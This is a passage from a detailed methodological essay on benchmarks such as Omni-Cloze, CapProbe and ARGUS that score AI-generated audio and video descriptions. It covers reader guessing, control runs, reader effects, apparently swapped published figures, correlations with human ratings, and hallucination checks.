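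Guessing distorts the scores of short descriptions most, because they leave more blanks to guess at. A description that is right about 10 per cent of the blanks, wrong about 1 per cent and silent on 89 per cent is as reliable as the longer one, since one in eleven statements is false in each. If the reader guesses blindly on a fifth of the unmentioned details, accuracy rises to 14.45 per cent and the wrong-choice rate to 14.35 per cent, so about half of the answered blanks appear to be wrong.

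This may partly explain why the weakest models on Omni-Cloze have the highest error rates among answered blanks. If the reader guessed blindly on just 1 per cent of the details that the old video-SALMONN left out, those guesses would produce about 0.7 percentage points of wrong choices, nearly all of its 0.8 per cent.

The same result suggests that the reader guessed far less than in the invented example. Video-SALMONN's descriptions gave it almost no relevant information, and it answered only 3.3 per cent of all blanks. Even if every answer was a guess, it guessed at most 3.3 per cent of the time. At that rate, blind guesses would account for about 1 percentage point of Omni-Captioner's 8.8 per cent wrong choices.

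That is reassuring, but Ma and colleagues do not report a run with no description, and weak descriptions are an imperfect substitute for one. A long description contains many related details that may lead the reader to guess the rest, so guessing could be more common with Omni-Captioner than with video-SALMONN. The figure also applies only to the reader that Ma and colleagues used.

### Answering from the clip itself

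*Closing the Verification Loop* used the blanks in another way, which shows both the value of a control and how easy it is to misread one. The researchers turned blanks from Omni-Cloze into separate multiple-choice questions and put them directly to two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models answered from the clip instead of describing it first. All figures are percentages of right answers:

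| Test | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Reader fills the blanks from the model's description | 13.8 | 25.8 |
| Model answers questions from the clip | 67.0 | 75.0 |
| Same, on questions filtered to need the sound | 54.5 | 59.3 |
| Same filtered questions, with sound from another clip | 9.7 | 12.9 |

The first two rows are only suggestive evidence that the models detect many details they don't write down, because a list of options directs a model to particular details in the audio and also allows it to guess. Even a model that detects no more than it writes would be expected to score higher with the list.

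Swapping in a different soundtrack tests for guessing, because it should have little effect on answers based only on the wording of the questions and options. The swap lowered accuracy by 44.8 points for the smaller model and 46.4 for the larger one, so most of the right answers on these questions depended on hearing the right sound.

However, the swapped-sound scores do not measure how easy the full set of questions is to guess. The paper calls the smaller set "question-only filtered", which presumably means that the researchers removed questions a model could answer without the sound. It does not give the exact rule or the number of questions left. Such a filter largely guarantees a low score without the right sound, which would help explain why both models scored below the 20 per cent expected from random choices among five options. Many of their answers may also have been "Not Given",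 which is sensible when the soundtrack belongs to another clip but still counts as wrong.

The drop from 75.0 to 59.3 per cent gives a hint about the size of the filtered set. Suppose that both figures come from the same original pool, and let x be the share of questions that the filter removed. The 7B model can't have scored more than 100 per cent on those, so

75.0 ≤ 100x + 59.3(1 − x)

So x is at least 0.39, meaning the filter would have removed at least 39 per cent of the questions, and more if the model got some of the removed ones wrong. Some of these may not have been guessable, because the filter may also have removed questions that the pictures could answer.

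The filtered set also makes it harder to compare answering with describing, because the paper gives no score for the descriptions on that set alongside the 59.3 per cent. The descriptions might score lower than 25.8 per cent there, if some of their right answers came from easily guessed blanks, or they might score higher.

### A guard against questions that reveal other answers

Turning a passage into separate questions creates a new way to leak answers, because the question-writer may identify one detail by mentioning another that is the answer to a different blank. For example, "What colour is the bicycle outside the bakery?" gives away the answer to a blank about the kind of shop.

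*Closing the Verification Loop* guards against this in two steps. First, the researchers instruct the language model that writes the questions to treat every other blank as unknown, and not to guess or mention what belongs there. The exceptions are blanks that can be answered from the pictures alone, which the researchers fill in beforehand because they don't use them as questions and the model needs a readable passage.

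Then a program searches each question for the answers to the other blanks. If it finds one as a whole word or phrase, the model must rewrite the question without those words. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the program flags the question so the researchers can remove it later.

The same search, run on the original passages, would find "delicious", "innovative", "peanuts" and the name of the bowling venue. It would miss "mac and cheese", because the listed answer is "macaroni and cheese", and it would wrongly flag common words such as "left". It also can't find clues that a reader has to work out, like the ten fallen pins that show that the bowler got a strike. Finding those requires a reader that tries to fill the blanks without seeing the description.

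### Controls in translation and summary tests

Forcada, Scarton and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Gap Filling as a Cheaper Alternative to Reading Comprehension Questionnaires*, tested machine translation by comparing how well people filled gaps with and without it. They took 36 German documents and removed words from one sentence in a professional English translation of each. Sixty English speakers tried to restore the words, sometimes with a machine translation as a hint and sometimes with only the sentence with gaps.

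With a machine translation as a hint, participants filled 58.2 per cent of the gaps with exactly the right word, compared with 19.3 per cent without it, a gain of about 39 percentage points. When the researchers also accepted common synonyms, the scores rose to 75.5 and 30.6 per cent. The four translation systems scored between 55.0 and 61.8 per cent, so the differences between them were much smaller than the gain from having a translation.

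Forcada and colleagues also tried to choose gaps that were hard to guess. A simple language model estimated the probability p(x) of each word x that could fill a gap, given the words around it. From these probabilities they calculated the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If four colours are equally likely for a bicycle, the entropy is 2 bits. If "key" has a probability of 97 per cent and three other words have 1 per cent each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. People without a hint filled 19.3 per cent of the high-entropy gaps and 25.8 per cent of randomly placed ones. The difference was in the expected direction but fell just short of statistical significance. Omni-Cloze could use a similar calculation to find blanks that the surrounding text makes too easy.

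Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon (2020), in *Fill in the BLANC*, automated the comparison for summaries. Their measure, BLANC, uses BERT, a language model trained to restore hidden words. The program hides about one word in six from a sentence of the original document, skipping words of fewer than four letters, and BERT tries to restore them twice. The first time, the summary stands in front of the sentence. The second time, a row of full stops of the same length takes its place, so that the length of the input can't explain any difference. The score is

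BLANC = accuracy with the summary − accuracy with the full stops

Suppose the program hides 1,000 words. BERT restores 120 of them only with the summary and 40 only with the full stops. The other 840 have the same result both times, so they don't affect the score. BLANC is then (120 − 40) / 1,000, or 0.08. Scores typically range from 0, for a useless summary, to 0.3.

A later measure by two of the same researchers added an upper limit. Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021), in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*, measured how much a document surprises a language model, based on the probability that the model gives to each word. They did this with no help, with the summary, and with the document itself as help. Their Shannon Score is

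(surprise with no help − surprise with the summary) / (surprise with no help − surprise with the document)

For a short article about a whale's record migration, the three figures were 580, 482 and 52, which gives a score of (580 − 482)/(580 − 52), or 0.19. A garbled summary with many of the same words reduced the surprise only from 580 to 540, for a score of 0.08.

Egan and colleagues also gave the model summaries of the wrong documents. Across 100 news articles, every correct summary scored higher than every wrong one. This rules out the possibility that any well-written news summary would help about equally.

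### Control runs for a fill-in test

Anyone running a fill-in test can adopt all three comparisons by keeping the passages, options and instructions the same and changing only the text the reader receives.

| Text given to the reader | Ideal result | If the result is different |
|---|---|---|
| No text | "Not Given" for every blank | Right choices point to clues in the passage or options, and wrong ones to blind guessing |
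| A description of another clip | "Not Given" for nearly every blank | The reader is using irrelevant statements, or the clips share details |
| The reference text | The right answer for every blank | The reader makes mistakes, or some blanks are faulty |

The run with no text directly measures how often the reader guesses. An empty space might confuse the reader, so the user could also try a neutral sentence such as "No description is available" and check that the results agree. A second version without the "Not Given" option forces the reader to choose. Accuracy well above 25 per cent then means that the passage and options contain clues, which another reader might use even if this one normally ignores them. Removing the passage as well shows how much of the problem comes from the options alone.

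One control run gives the reader a description of a different clip. If the passage is about bowling and the description is about cooking, almost any answer the reader gives is unjustified. A description of another bowling match is a harder test, because it may truthfully mention a strike, high-fives and a cheering crowd that also fit the first match. Accuracy with this description shows how well a generic account of bowling would score. Wrong choices are harder to interpret here, because a reader that picks the other match's venue is only following the text. The description should come from the model under test, so that its length and style match those in the real run.

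Giving the reader the reference text sets a practical upper limit on the score. If the reader scores 96 per cent with a text that contains all the answers, the tested models didn't cause the missing 4 points. *Closing the Verification Loop*, which also uses questions of this kind in training, assumes that the reference text will score close to 100 per cent, and this run would check that assumption. The test is easy, however, because the passage with the blanks shares most of its wording with the reference text, so the reader can match phrases. Vasilyev and colleagues faced a similar problem with summaries that copied whole sentences, and suggested leaving those sentences out of the calculation. For a fill-in test, the user could have a language model reword the reference text and check that no details have changed.

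The runs with no text and with the reference text don't depend on the tested model, so the user only has to repeat them after changing the reader, its instructions or the blanks.

### Correcting the rates and removing bad blanks

The run with no text also makes it possible to estimate how much guessing has changed a model's results. Let R₀, G₀ and W₀ be the accuracy, not-given rate and wrong-choice rate in that run, and R, G and W the rates with the model's descriptions. If the reader guesses in the same way in both runs, the share of blanks that the descriptions don't address is

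s = G / G₀

The corrected accuracy is then R − s × R₀, and the corrected wrong-choice rate is W − s × W₀.

In the earlier example, the reader guessed on a fifth of the unmentioned details and got a quarter of its guesses right. With no text, it would get 5 per cent of all blanks right and 15 per cent wrong, and choose "Not Given" for 80 per cent. So s is 36 / 0.80, or 45 per cent. The corrected accuracy is 52.25 − 2.25 = 50 per cent, and the corrected wrong-choice rate is 11.75 − 6.75 = 5 per cent, which are the true values.

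In practice, the correction is best treated as a rough estimate, because the reader probably doesn't guess in the same way in both runs. Models tend to mention obvious details, so the blanks the text leaves unanswered may be harder to guess than average. A detailed description may also make the reader more willing to guess. If the correction is large, the blanks need checking.

One way to find the blanks that are easiest to guess is to have several models fill them in without the description. Similarly, *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, has three language models answer each item without seeing the question and flags the item if a majority answer correctly.

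Some good blanks will fail this check by luck. If three models guess independently among four options, at least two will be right about 16 per cent of the time. Removing those blanks makes the remaining ones look harder to guess than they are, as probably happened with the filtered questions about sound. The user should therefore repeat the control run with models that took no part in the selection.

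Even then, some clues may survive. GoldenSwag is a filtered version of HellaSwag on which models that see only the options score lower than they do on the original. But *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that a model trained to exploit such clues reached 93 per cent on GoldenSwag, compared with 87 per cent on HellaSwag. An ordinary reader has no such training, so a control run with the actual reader is a better guide to its scores than a specially trained model's best score.

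## How stable the score is, and whether people agree with it

Ma and colleagues describe their test as stable, efficient and reliable. Anyone can check its efficiency by counting calls. Stability can mean several things, and the evidence differs for each.

| What changes | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| Nothing, someone just runs the test again | None for Omni-Cloze or CapProbe |
| The reader | Two experiments, each with three tested models |
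| The research group | No planned replication, but several papers give scores for the same models |
| People judge the descriptions instead | One ranking of seven models, and one set of ratings |

### Running the test again

The score may change when someone repeats the test, because the tested model may write a different description or the reader may fill in the blanks differently for the same description. Ma and colleagues expect Omni-Cloze to reduce randomness and "judgment drift" in the reader, because it needs one call where VDC needs 38, and the reader only looks up details and picks letters.

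The simpler task probably makes the score more stable. A reader that picks one of five letters can vary less than one that writes a free answer, and no judge adds further errors. If each of VDC's two steps went wrong 2 per cent of the time, about 4 per cent of its results would be affected, compared with 2 per cent for a single step.

The number of calls is a weaker argument. Random errors in separate calls partly cancel out, whereas an error in a single call can affect all thirty answers. The reader also writes its answers in sequence, so an early mistake can influence later ones.

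None of this matters much for the benchmark's total. If the reader were equally likely to choose the right answer or "Not Given" on 5 per cent of the blanks, and its choices were independent, the total accuracy over 69,600 blanks would have a standard deviation of only 0.04 percentage points between runs. For a single description with 30 blanks, it would be 2 points. VDC's 19 questions would give 2.6 points on the same assumption, so the smaller variation here comes from having more blanks, not from making fewer calls. This mainly matters to people who compare two descriptions of the same clip, as developers do when they train a model on the score.

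These numbers are invented because Ma and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also don't name the reader, so nobody else can repeat their test exactly. They did remove one source of variation by having the open models always choose the most probable next word. *Closing the Verification Loop* similarly set its readers' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. But a reader without randomness can still make mistakes, and it will repeat them in every run.

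The missing experiment would take little effort. Running the reader five times on the same saved descriptions would show how much its answers vary, and having the tested model write new descriptions would show how much the results of the whole test vary.

### Changing the reader

For CapProbe, Huang and colleagues gave the descriptions by their three best models to two more readers, with the same questions and instructions. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

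| Tested model | Reader: Qwen3-32B | Reader: Qwen3-8B | Reader: Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.7 | 43.3 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.1 | 38.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 61.9 | 38.1 | 73.1 |

The models rank in the same order with every reader, but scores from different readers can't be compared. Replacing Qwen3-8B with Llama as the reader adds about 35 points, while the three models are never more than 7 points apart. If one team tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with Qwen3-8B and another tested GPT-5.5 with Qwen3-32B, GPT-5.5 would score higher, at 47.5 per cent against 43.3. When Qwen3-32B reads both, Gemini leads by 21 points.

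Lucky guesses by readers that decline less often can't explain the whole gap. If Llama had matched Qwen3-32B's right answers on Gemini's descriptions and guessed blindly on the 26.3 per cent of questions that Qwen3-32B declined, it would have gained 6.6 points (26.3 × 0.25) and reached 75.3 per cent, but it scored 78.2 per cent. The same calculation leaves about 3 points unexplained for each of the other two models. Llama may have used clues in the questions and options, made reasonable inferences that Qwen3-32B refused to make, or got some questions right that Qwen3-32B got wrong.

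The readers' agreement on the order doesn't make Qwen3.7-Plus's lead over Qwen3.5-397B more certain, because they all read the same descriptions of the same images. That lead is small enough to be chance with the first reader and is no larger with the other two. Gemini's lead of 3.9 to 5.7 points is more convincing.

Huang and colleagues published only the accuracies for the two extra readers, so it is unknown whether the same model hallucinates most with every reader. With one reader, accuracy when answered differs by less than two points across all thirteen models, so another reader could well change that ranking.

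*Closing the Verification Loop* has a similar experiment on the Omni-Cloze blanks about sound. The researchers saved the descriptions by three versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni and changed only the reader:

| Tested model | Reader: Qwen3.6-27B | Reader: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 14.1 | 16.3 | +2.2 |
| After ordinary training on detailed descriptions | 57.1 | 59.5 | +2.4 |
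| After further training with the paper's own method | 58.9 | 61.7 | +2.8 |

These readers agree much more closely than CapProbe's two small readers, perhaps because they are newer and at least Qwen3.6-27B is far larger. The models again rank in the same order with both readers. But the paper's method improves on ordinary training by only 1.8 points with Qwen and 2.2 with Gemini, so even this small difference between readers matters. Comparing the ordinary model's score from Gemini (59.5) with the improved model's score from Qwen (58.9) would suggest that the method had made the model worse.

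### The same models in different papers

Several papers report Omni-Cloze scores for the same models, and the scores often disagree, partly because the benchmark has changed. The scores that *Closing the Verification Loop* lists for Omni-Captioner and Gemini 2.5 Pro match those that Ma and colleagues published for the version with 2,320 clips, not those for the version with 2,340. Between the two versions, each of the eight models' total accuracy rose by 0.8 to 5.9 points, but their ranking stayed the same.

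A different version doesn't explain the next set of differences as easily. Rong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AudioMap*, trained a model to write detailed, timed descriptions of sound, and compared it with many of the models that Ma and colleagues had tested. All figures are accuracies in per cent on the blanks about sound:

| Tested model | Input | Ma and colleagues | Rong and colleagues | Difference |
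|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Audio | Sound | 35.8 | 38.9 | +3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Sound | 42.6 | 47.3 | +4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sound | 48.0 | 57.9 | +9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Sound | 25.8 | 28.0 | +2.2 |
| MiDashengLM | Sound | 19.5 | 25.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Sound | 22.2 | 0.9 | −21.3 |
| Audio-Captioner | Sound | 53.2 | 53.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Sound and video | 44.1 | 55.2 | +11.1 |
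| Omni-Captioner | Sound and video | 54.5 | 54.5 | 0 |

The scores match only for Audio-Captioner and Omni-Captioner, which Ma and colleagues trained themselves. Rong and colleagues probably copied these two scores and reran the other models.

A different reader could account for part of the gap. But in both reader experiments, changing the reader moved every model's score in the same direction, whereas here the differences range from −21 to +11 points. Google may also have updated Gemini 2.5 Pro between the two studies, but that can't explain the largest change, which was in Qwen2-Audio, a model with downloadable weights.

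The prompt is a more likely cause, at least for Qwen2-Audio. Its score of 0.9 per cent means that its descriptions gave the reader almost no useful information, as would happen if it answered a new prompt with a single sentence. The prompt may also have helped Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rong and colleagues were interested in sound, so they may have asked for it explicitly even when they also supplied the video, while Ma and colleagues wanted descriptions of everything. But Qwen2.5-Omni still scored much lower with video than without it in Rong and colleagues' tests (15.7 against 28.0 per cent), so if the prompt did ask for sound, it didn't help every model.

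The test format may differ too. According to an appendix, *Closing the Verification Loop* also uses its separate questions to score descriptions, so its new scores may not be comparable with those it took from Ma and colleagues.

### Slips in a table that others copied

Omni-Captioner's 54.5 per cent is probably a mistake. On the larger version of Omni-Cloze, weighting each model's three accuracies by the number of blanks reproduced all the published totals. For the version with 2,320 clips, which has 36,362 visual blanks, 23,413 about sound and 9,825 that need both, the same check fails for three of the eight models in the main results table:

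| Model | Visual, as printed | Sound, as printed | Total from printed figures | Total with the two swapped | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.4 | 36.2 | 30.8 | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 18.3 | 14.1 | 17.4 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Omni-Captioner | 57.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.4 |

Swapping the visual and sound figures gives the published total every time. A more detailed table in Ma and colleagues' appendix confirms this for Omni-Captioner, listing 57.0 per cent for the sound blanks and 54.6 per cent for the visual ones. The appendix repeats the apparent swap for the other two models, but their not-given and wrong-choice totals are also correct only after swapping.

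*Closing the Verification Loop* measured 14.13 per cent for Qwen2.5-Omni on the blanks about sound, which matches the printed 14.1 and is evidence against a swap. The match is more likely a coincidence, since all three totals fit the swapped figures, but a swap is less certain for this model than for Omni-Captioner.

Later papers measured their progress against Omni-Captioner's uncorrected score of 54.5. *Closing the Verification Loop* claims a lead of 4.4 points over that score, but its lead over the corrected score of 57.0 is 1.9 points, which is smaller than the effect of changing the reader.

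### Rankings that mix old and new scores

Copying some scores and measuring others can change the ranking even when every number is correct. On the blanks about sound, with video as input, Omni-Captioner beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10.4 points in Ma and colleagues' main table but loses by 0.7 in Rong and colleagues' table, which copies Omni-Captioner's score unchanged. Its score under the new conditions is unknown. A more generous reader would raise it, but a better prompt might not, since Ma and colleagues trained Omni-Captioner without any text prompt.

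Tables that mix old and new scores can also exaggerate progress. *Closing the Verification Loop* lists a new score of 59.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro beside the old score of 44.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gain of 15.4 points. Rong and colleagues list the same 59.5, but their new score for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 55.2, so the gain is only 4.3 points. The two papers share several researchers, so the identical 59.5 may come from a single run and doesn't count as a replication.

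The same problem affects the latest scores. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) uses Omni-Cloze to test how well Alibaba's model describes videos. Alibaba's chart, reproduced in The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video*, gives 64.8 per cent for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and 57.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Wizwand's online leaderboard, *Caption on Omni-Cloze*, lists 63 per cent for the Flash version. Rong and colleagues found that Gemini scored higher than Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, with 59.5 per cent against 52.7.

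Both results could be right if Alibaba used all the blanks, since Rong and colleagues' figures appear to cover only those about sound. Qwen would then need to be much better than Gemini at everything else. About a third of the blanks are about sound, so to reach 64.8 per cent overall Qwen would have to score about 71 per cent on the rest:

(64.8 − 0.336 × 52.7) / 0.664 = 70.9

That is 18 points above its score for sound. Among the eight models Ma and colleagues tested, the largest such gap is 13 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its figures swapped back. A model could have an 18-point gap, but differences in prompts or readers probably contributed too.

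The highest published scores on the blanks about sound come from the two newer methods. The 7-billion-parameter AudioMap model scored 64.9 per cent with video as input. *Closing the Verification Loop* reports 68.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro when it could check its first draft by listening to the sound again. The check also raised its wrong-choice rate from 3.0 to 4.7 per cent.

Huang and colleagues recommend that everyone use the same reader or share the reader's answers. Sharing the descriptions too would be more useful, because another team could then give them all to one reader without rerunning the tested models.

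### How people ranked the models

A repeatable score can still measure something people don't care about. To check this, Ma and colleagues showed annotators pairs of descriptions that different models had written of the same clip, and asked about their "detailedness". They collected 500 comparisons between seven models: three versions of Gemini, VideoLLaMA 2, Qwen2.5-Omni, video-SALMONN 2 and Omni-Captioner.

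They turned the comparisons into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. Every model starts with 1,000 points. If A and B are the current ratings of two models, the expected result for the first is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

The winner then gains 32 × (1 − E) points, where E is its own expected result, and the loser drops by the same amount. A win between equally rated models moves each rating by 16 points, while a model already 400 points ahead gains only about 3 for winning. Because the ratings change after every comparison, they depend somewhat on the order of the comparisons. Seven models form 21 pairs, so each pair was compared about 24 times on average.

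Ma and colleagues then calculated the correlation between these ratings and the models' scores on three tests. A correlation of 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean there is no linear relationship. Omni-Cloze had the highest correlation, 0.91, followed by VDC with 0.86 and the event-counting test of video-SALMONN 2 with 0.83. They suggest that Omni-Cloze did best because its single call makes it more stable.

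Seven models are too few to support that ranking. The usual way to find a 95 per cent interval for a correlation r is to convert it to a quantity z, whose standard error depends only on the number of models n:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.91, z is 1.53. With seven models the standard error is 0.5, so the interval for z is 1.53 ± 0.98, or 0.55 to 2.51. Converting back gives a correlation between 0.50 and 0.99. The method is only approximate for so few models, but it shows how uncertain the results are:

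| Test | Correlation | 95% interval with seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Cloze | 0.91 | 0.50 to 0.99 |
| VDC | 0.86 | 0.30 to 0.98 |
| video-SALMONN 2 | 0.83 | 0.21 to 0.97 |

The intervals overlap almost completely. It is also unclear which models the VDC figure covers, because Ma and colleagues' table of VDC results includes only three of the seven.

The correlation can also be high despite large disagreements, because the models' accuracies on Omni-Cloze vary so widely, from 6.6 per cent for VideoLLaMA 2 to 56.4 per cent for Omni-Captioner. If people's ratings matched the accuracies exactly, except that the four models in the middle were in reverse order, the correlation would still be 0.91. The study is therefore good evidence that Omni-Cloze can distinguish very sparse descriptions from very detailed ones, which is not hard. It provides little evidence about how well Omni-Cloze ranks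 models with similar accuracies.

### Detail is not truth

The annotators answered a question about detail, so the study can't show whether the wrong-choice rate measures hallucination. In the bicycle example, an annotator who had watched the clip could still reasonably prefer the description with the red bicycle and the imaginary dog, because it looks more detailed than the accurate one about a woman, a bicycle and a shop.

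The published figures suggest that something like this happened. Across the seven models, the wrong-choice rate has a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy. If accuracy has a correlation of 0.91 with people's ratings, then the wrong-choice rate must have a correlation of at least 0.7 with those ratings. This means the models that people rated highly tended to have higher wrong-choice rates.

Length may explain much of the agreement. Omni-Captioner was trained on very long descriptions, and a long description tends to look detailed. Ma and colleagues don't report how well word count alone would predict the ratings. If it predicted them almost as well as Omni-Cloze does, the 0.91 would be much less impressive.

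Rong and colleagues did ask people about truth. In their study, 23 participants rated descriptions from 1 to 5 in four respects. The table compares their own model with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| What people rated | AudioMap | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of events | 4.56 | 4.34 |
| Fine detail | 4.75 | 4.06 |
| Correctness | 4.38 | 4.19 |
| Timing | 4.41 | 4.19 |

People preferred AudioMap in every respect, and Omni-Cloze also ranks it higher, but its advantage with people was largest for detail and smallest for correctness. This suggests that Omni-Cloze accuracy is more closely related to how much a model's descriptions include than to how reliable they are. However, the comparison covers only two models, and Rong and colleagues don't report either model's wrong-choice rate. Participants may also have missed errors, since checking every statement in a long description of a sound recording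 takes patience.

In a better study, people would judge which description is more detailed and, separately, which contains fewer false statements. Their answers could then be compared with the not-given rate and the error rate among answered blanks. Using thirty models instead of seven would also narrow the interval around 0.91 to about 0.82 to 0.96.

Ma and colleagues could get a more precise result from their existing comparisons by counting how often people chose the description with the higher Omni-Cloze score, instead of reducing 500 judgements to seven ratings. If people chose that description in 80 per cent of the pairs, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points. Looking only at pairs with similar scores would show how small a difference people can still notice.

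## False statements that no blank covers, and the reversed test

A fill-in test finds errors only in the details that its blanks cover, so a model can add any number of false statements elsewhere without lowering its score. Suppose the description of the bicycle clip, with the red bicycle and the barking dog, had ten more false sentences, such as that a juggler performs beside the bicycle, a police car drives past or it starts to snow. If none of them concerns the bicycle's colour, the kind of shop or the thing that rings, a careful reader still fills the three blanks with one right answer, one wrong choice and one "Not Given". All three rates stay at 33 per cent, although most of the description is now invented.

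The test catches some inventions by chance. If the model adds a ringing phone, the reader may choose "phone" instead of "church bell". But many inventions have nothing to do with any blank. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from a SpongeBob cartoon, in which a model mistook the impact lines drawn around a sack for spraying water and wrote that SpongeBob was being drenched. A blank about the sack would not have revealed this.

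Ma and colleagues explain that such invented details are hard to measure because a detail missing from the reference text may still be in the clip.

### When the reference text doesn't mention a detail

Tests that compare a generated text with a reference text need a rule for such details, and researchers have chosen opposite ones. One score in *OmniCapBench* (2026) measures how many of the generated text's facts the reference text supports, so a fact the reference text doesn't mention lowers the score just as a contradicted one does. The judge in *Frames2LoRA* (2026) penalises an extra detail only if it directly contradicts the reference text.

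If the reference text mentions neither the real cat in the bakery window nor the imaginary dog, a model loses marks for both under the first rule and for neither under the second.

A fuller reference text would help, but a complete one is hard to produce. In *ALOHa*, Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024) match each object in an image description with the most similar object in the reference descriptions, and treat poor matches as likely hallucinations. To fill gaps in the references, they add objects that an image-recognition program finds in the picture. On their main test set, this raised average precision, which measures how well the scores identify descriptions with hallucinations, from 48.4 to only 48.6 per cent. They warn that the reference descriptions must still cover the image's important details.

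The alternative is to check the generated text against the source. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) does this in a benchmark of 160 images. It checks for false claims by comparing the generated text with the image, and for missing facts by comparing the text with a human description.

### Asking questions about the generated text

Questions can be used in the same way if they are written from the generated text and answered from the source. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) used an early form of this reversed test in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*. They answered the same questions once from a summary and once from its source, and expected similar answers if the summary was accurate.

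*Closing the Verification Loop* applies the idea to descriptions of sound. Its method, Self-Check Captioning, uses the reversed test to choose the best of four drafts:

1. The model writes four descriptions of a clip from its sound and pictures. For one draft it always picks the most probable next word, and for the other three it picks words with some randomness.
2. A separate language model lists every individual claim about the sound in each draft. It turns each claim into a question with five options: the claim itself, three slightly altered versions and "Not given".
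3. The model that wrote the drafts answers the questions from the sound alone, without seeing the pictures or the draft.
4. The draft with the largest share of surviving claims wins.

If Q is the set of questions from draft y, the score is

S(y) = (1 / |Q|) × Σ 1[a(q) = c(q)]

Here a(q) is the answer the model gives after listening, c(q) is the option that matches the draft, and the bracket is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. If a draft makes 40 claims and the model's answers agree with 34 of them, the draft's score is 0.85.

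Here, "Not given" instead means that the sound doesn't support a detail in the description. For the invented barking dog, the options might be a dog, a fox, a wolf, a seal and "Not given", and only "Not given" is right. A model that never chose "Not given" and guessed evenly among the four animals would confirm a quarter of such invented details.

The score also favours cautious drafts. A draft with ten claims that all survive scores 1.0, while a draft with 40 claims of which 38 survive scores 0.95, although it contains nearly four times as much confirmed information. Vague claims also have an advantage, since "a sound in the background" is easier to confirm than "a church bell".

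### When the same model writes and checks

Hiding the draft prevents the model from simply agreeing with its own words, but the model can still make the same mistake twice. In one example from *Closing the Verification Loop*, a model described a woman's voice as male. If that was a slip in wording, listening again should correct it. But if the model consistently hears this voice as male, the check won't catch the false claim. Worse, a draft that correctly mentions a woman will lose a point, so the selection will favour drafts with the mistake.

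The effect on the score is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of claims that are true, a the share of true claims that the answering model confirms, and b the share of false claims that it confirms. The measured score is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose that 80 per cent of the claims are true and the answering model confirms 95 per cent of those. If an independent model confirms 10 per cent of the false claims, the score is 0.76 + 0.02, or 78 per cent. If the model that wrote the description checks its own claims and confirms 60 per cent of the false ones, the score rises to 0.76 + 0.12, or 88 per cent, although the description is no more accurate.

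*ARGUS* (2025), a benchmark for video descriptions, provides some evidence about self-checking. For each of 50 videos, a model received the video and each line of its own description, and judged whether the line was true. Its accuracy had a −0.48 correlation with its hallucination score, so it tended to be less accurate on videos where it had hallucinated more. We would expect this if the model often judged its own false lines to be true. A model that always answered "true" would have a correlation close to −1, because its accuracy on each video would be the share of lines that were true.

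An independent checker avoids this problem but has its own limits. *Closing the Verification Loop* used one to audit 1,000 descriptions from its training data, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had written and then revised after listening to the sound alone. A language model extracted claims about sounds other than speech, and OpenFLAM, which finds described sounds in a recording, checked each one. It confirmed 3,770 of the 3,985 claims (94.6 per cent), failed to confirm 151 and gave uncertain results for 64.

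The audit covered only about four claims per description, and the researchers had excluded very faint sounds and anything that OpenFLAM couldn't reliably recognise. The remaining claims were probably easier than average to get right. Looking for the same sounds in the wrong recordings would show how often OpenFLAM detects a sound that isn't there.

The published results don't isolate the benefit of choosing among drafts, so that benefit is unknown. The nearest evidence is that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate on the Omni-Cloze blanks about sound after it checked its draft. Its error rate among answered blanks also rose, from 4.8 to 6.4 per cent, so checking mainly added details. Checking may also have removed invented events, but Omni-Cloze would not detect their removal.

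### Comparing sentences in both directions

Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues designed ARGUS to compare whole sentences instead of asking questions. It has 500 videos, averaging 26 seconds, with detailed reference descriptions that people wrote or corrected. GPT-4o acts as the judge. It receives the reference description and the generated one, and labels each generated sentence in three ways:

- **Type:** a summary, a visual description or an action.
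- **Verdict:** supported by the reference description, contradicted by it, or undetermined.
- **Evidence:** the reference sentence that supports it, if there is one.

A contradicted or undetermined sentence costs one point. Supported actions in the wrong order cost 0.1 points for each reversed pair, and a program finds the matching of sentences that gives the lowest total. To compare descriptions of different lengths, Rawal and colleagues divide the total by a maximum:

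hallucination cost = total points / ((n − d) + 0.1 × d(d − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of generated sentences and d is the number of supported actions. The result is usually higher than the actual percentage of false sentences. Suppose a description has 20 sentences, of which 8 are unsupported and 6 are supported actions in the right order. The result is 8 / (14 + 1.5), or 52 per cent, although only 40 per cent of the sentences are unsupported.

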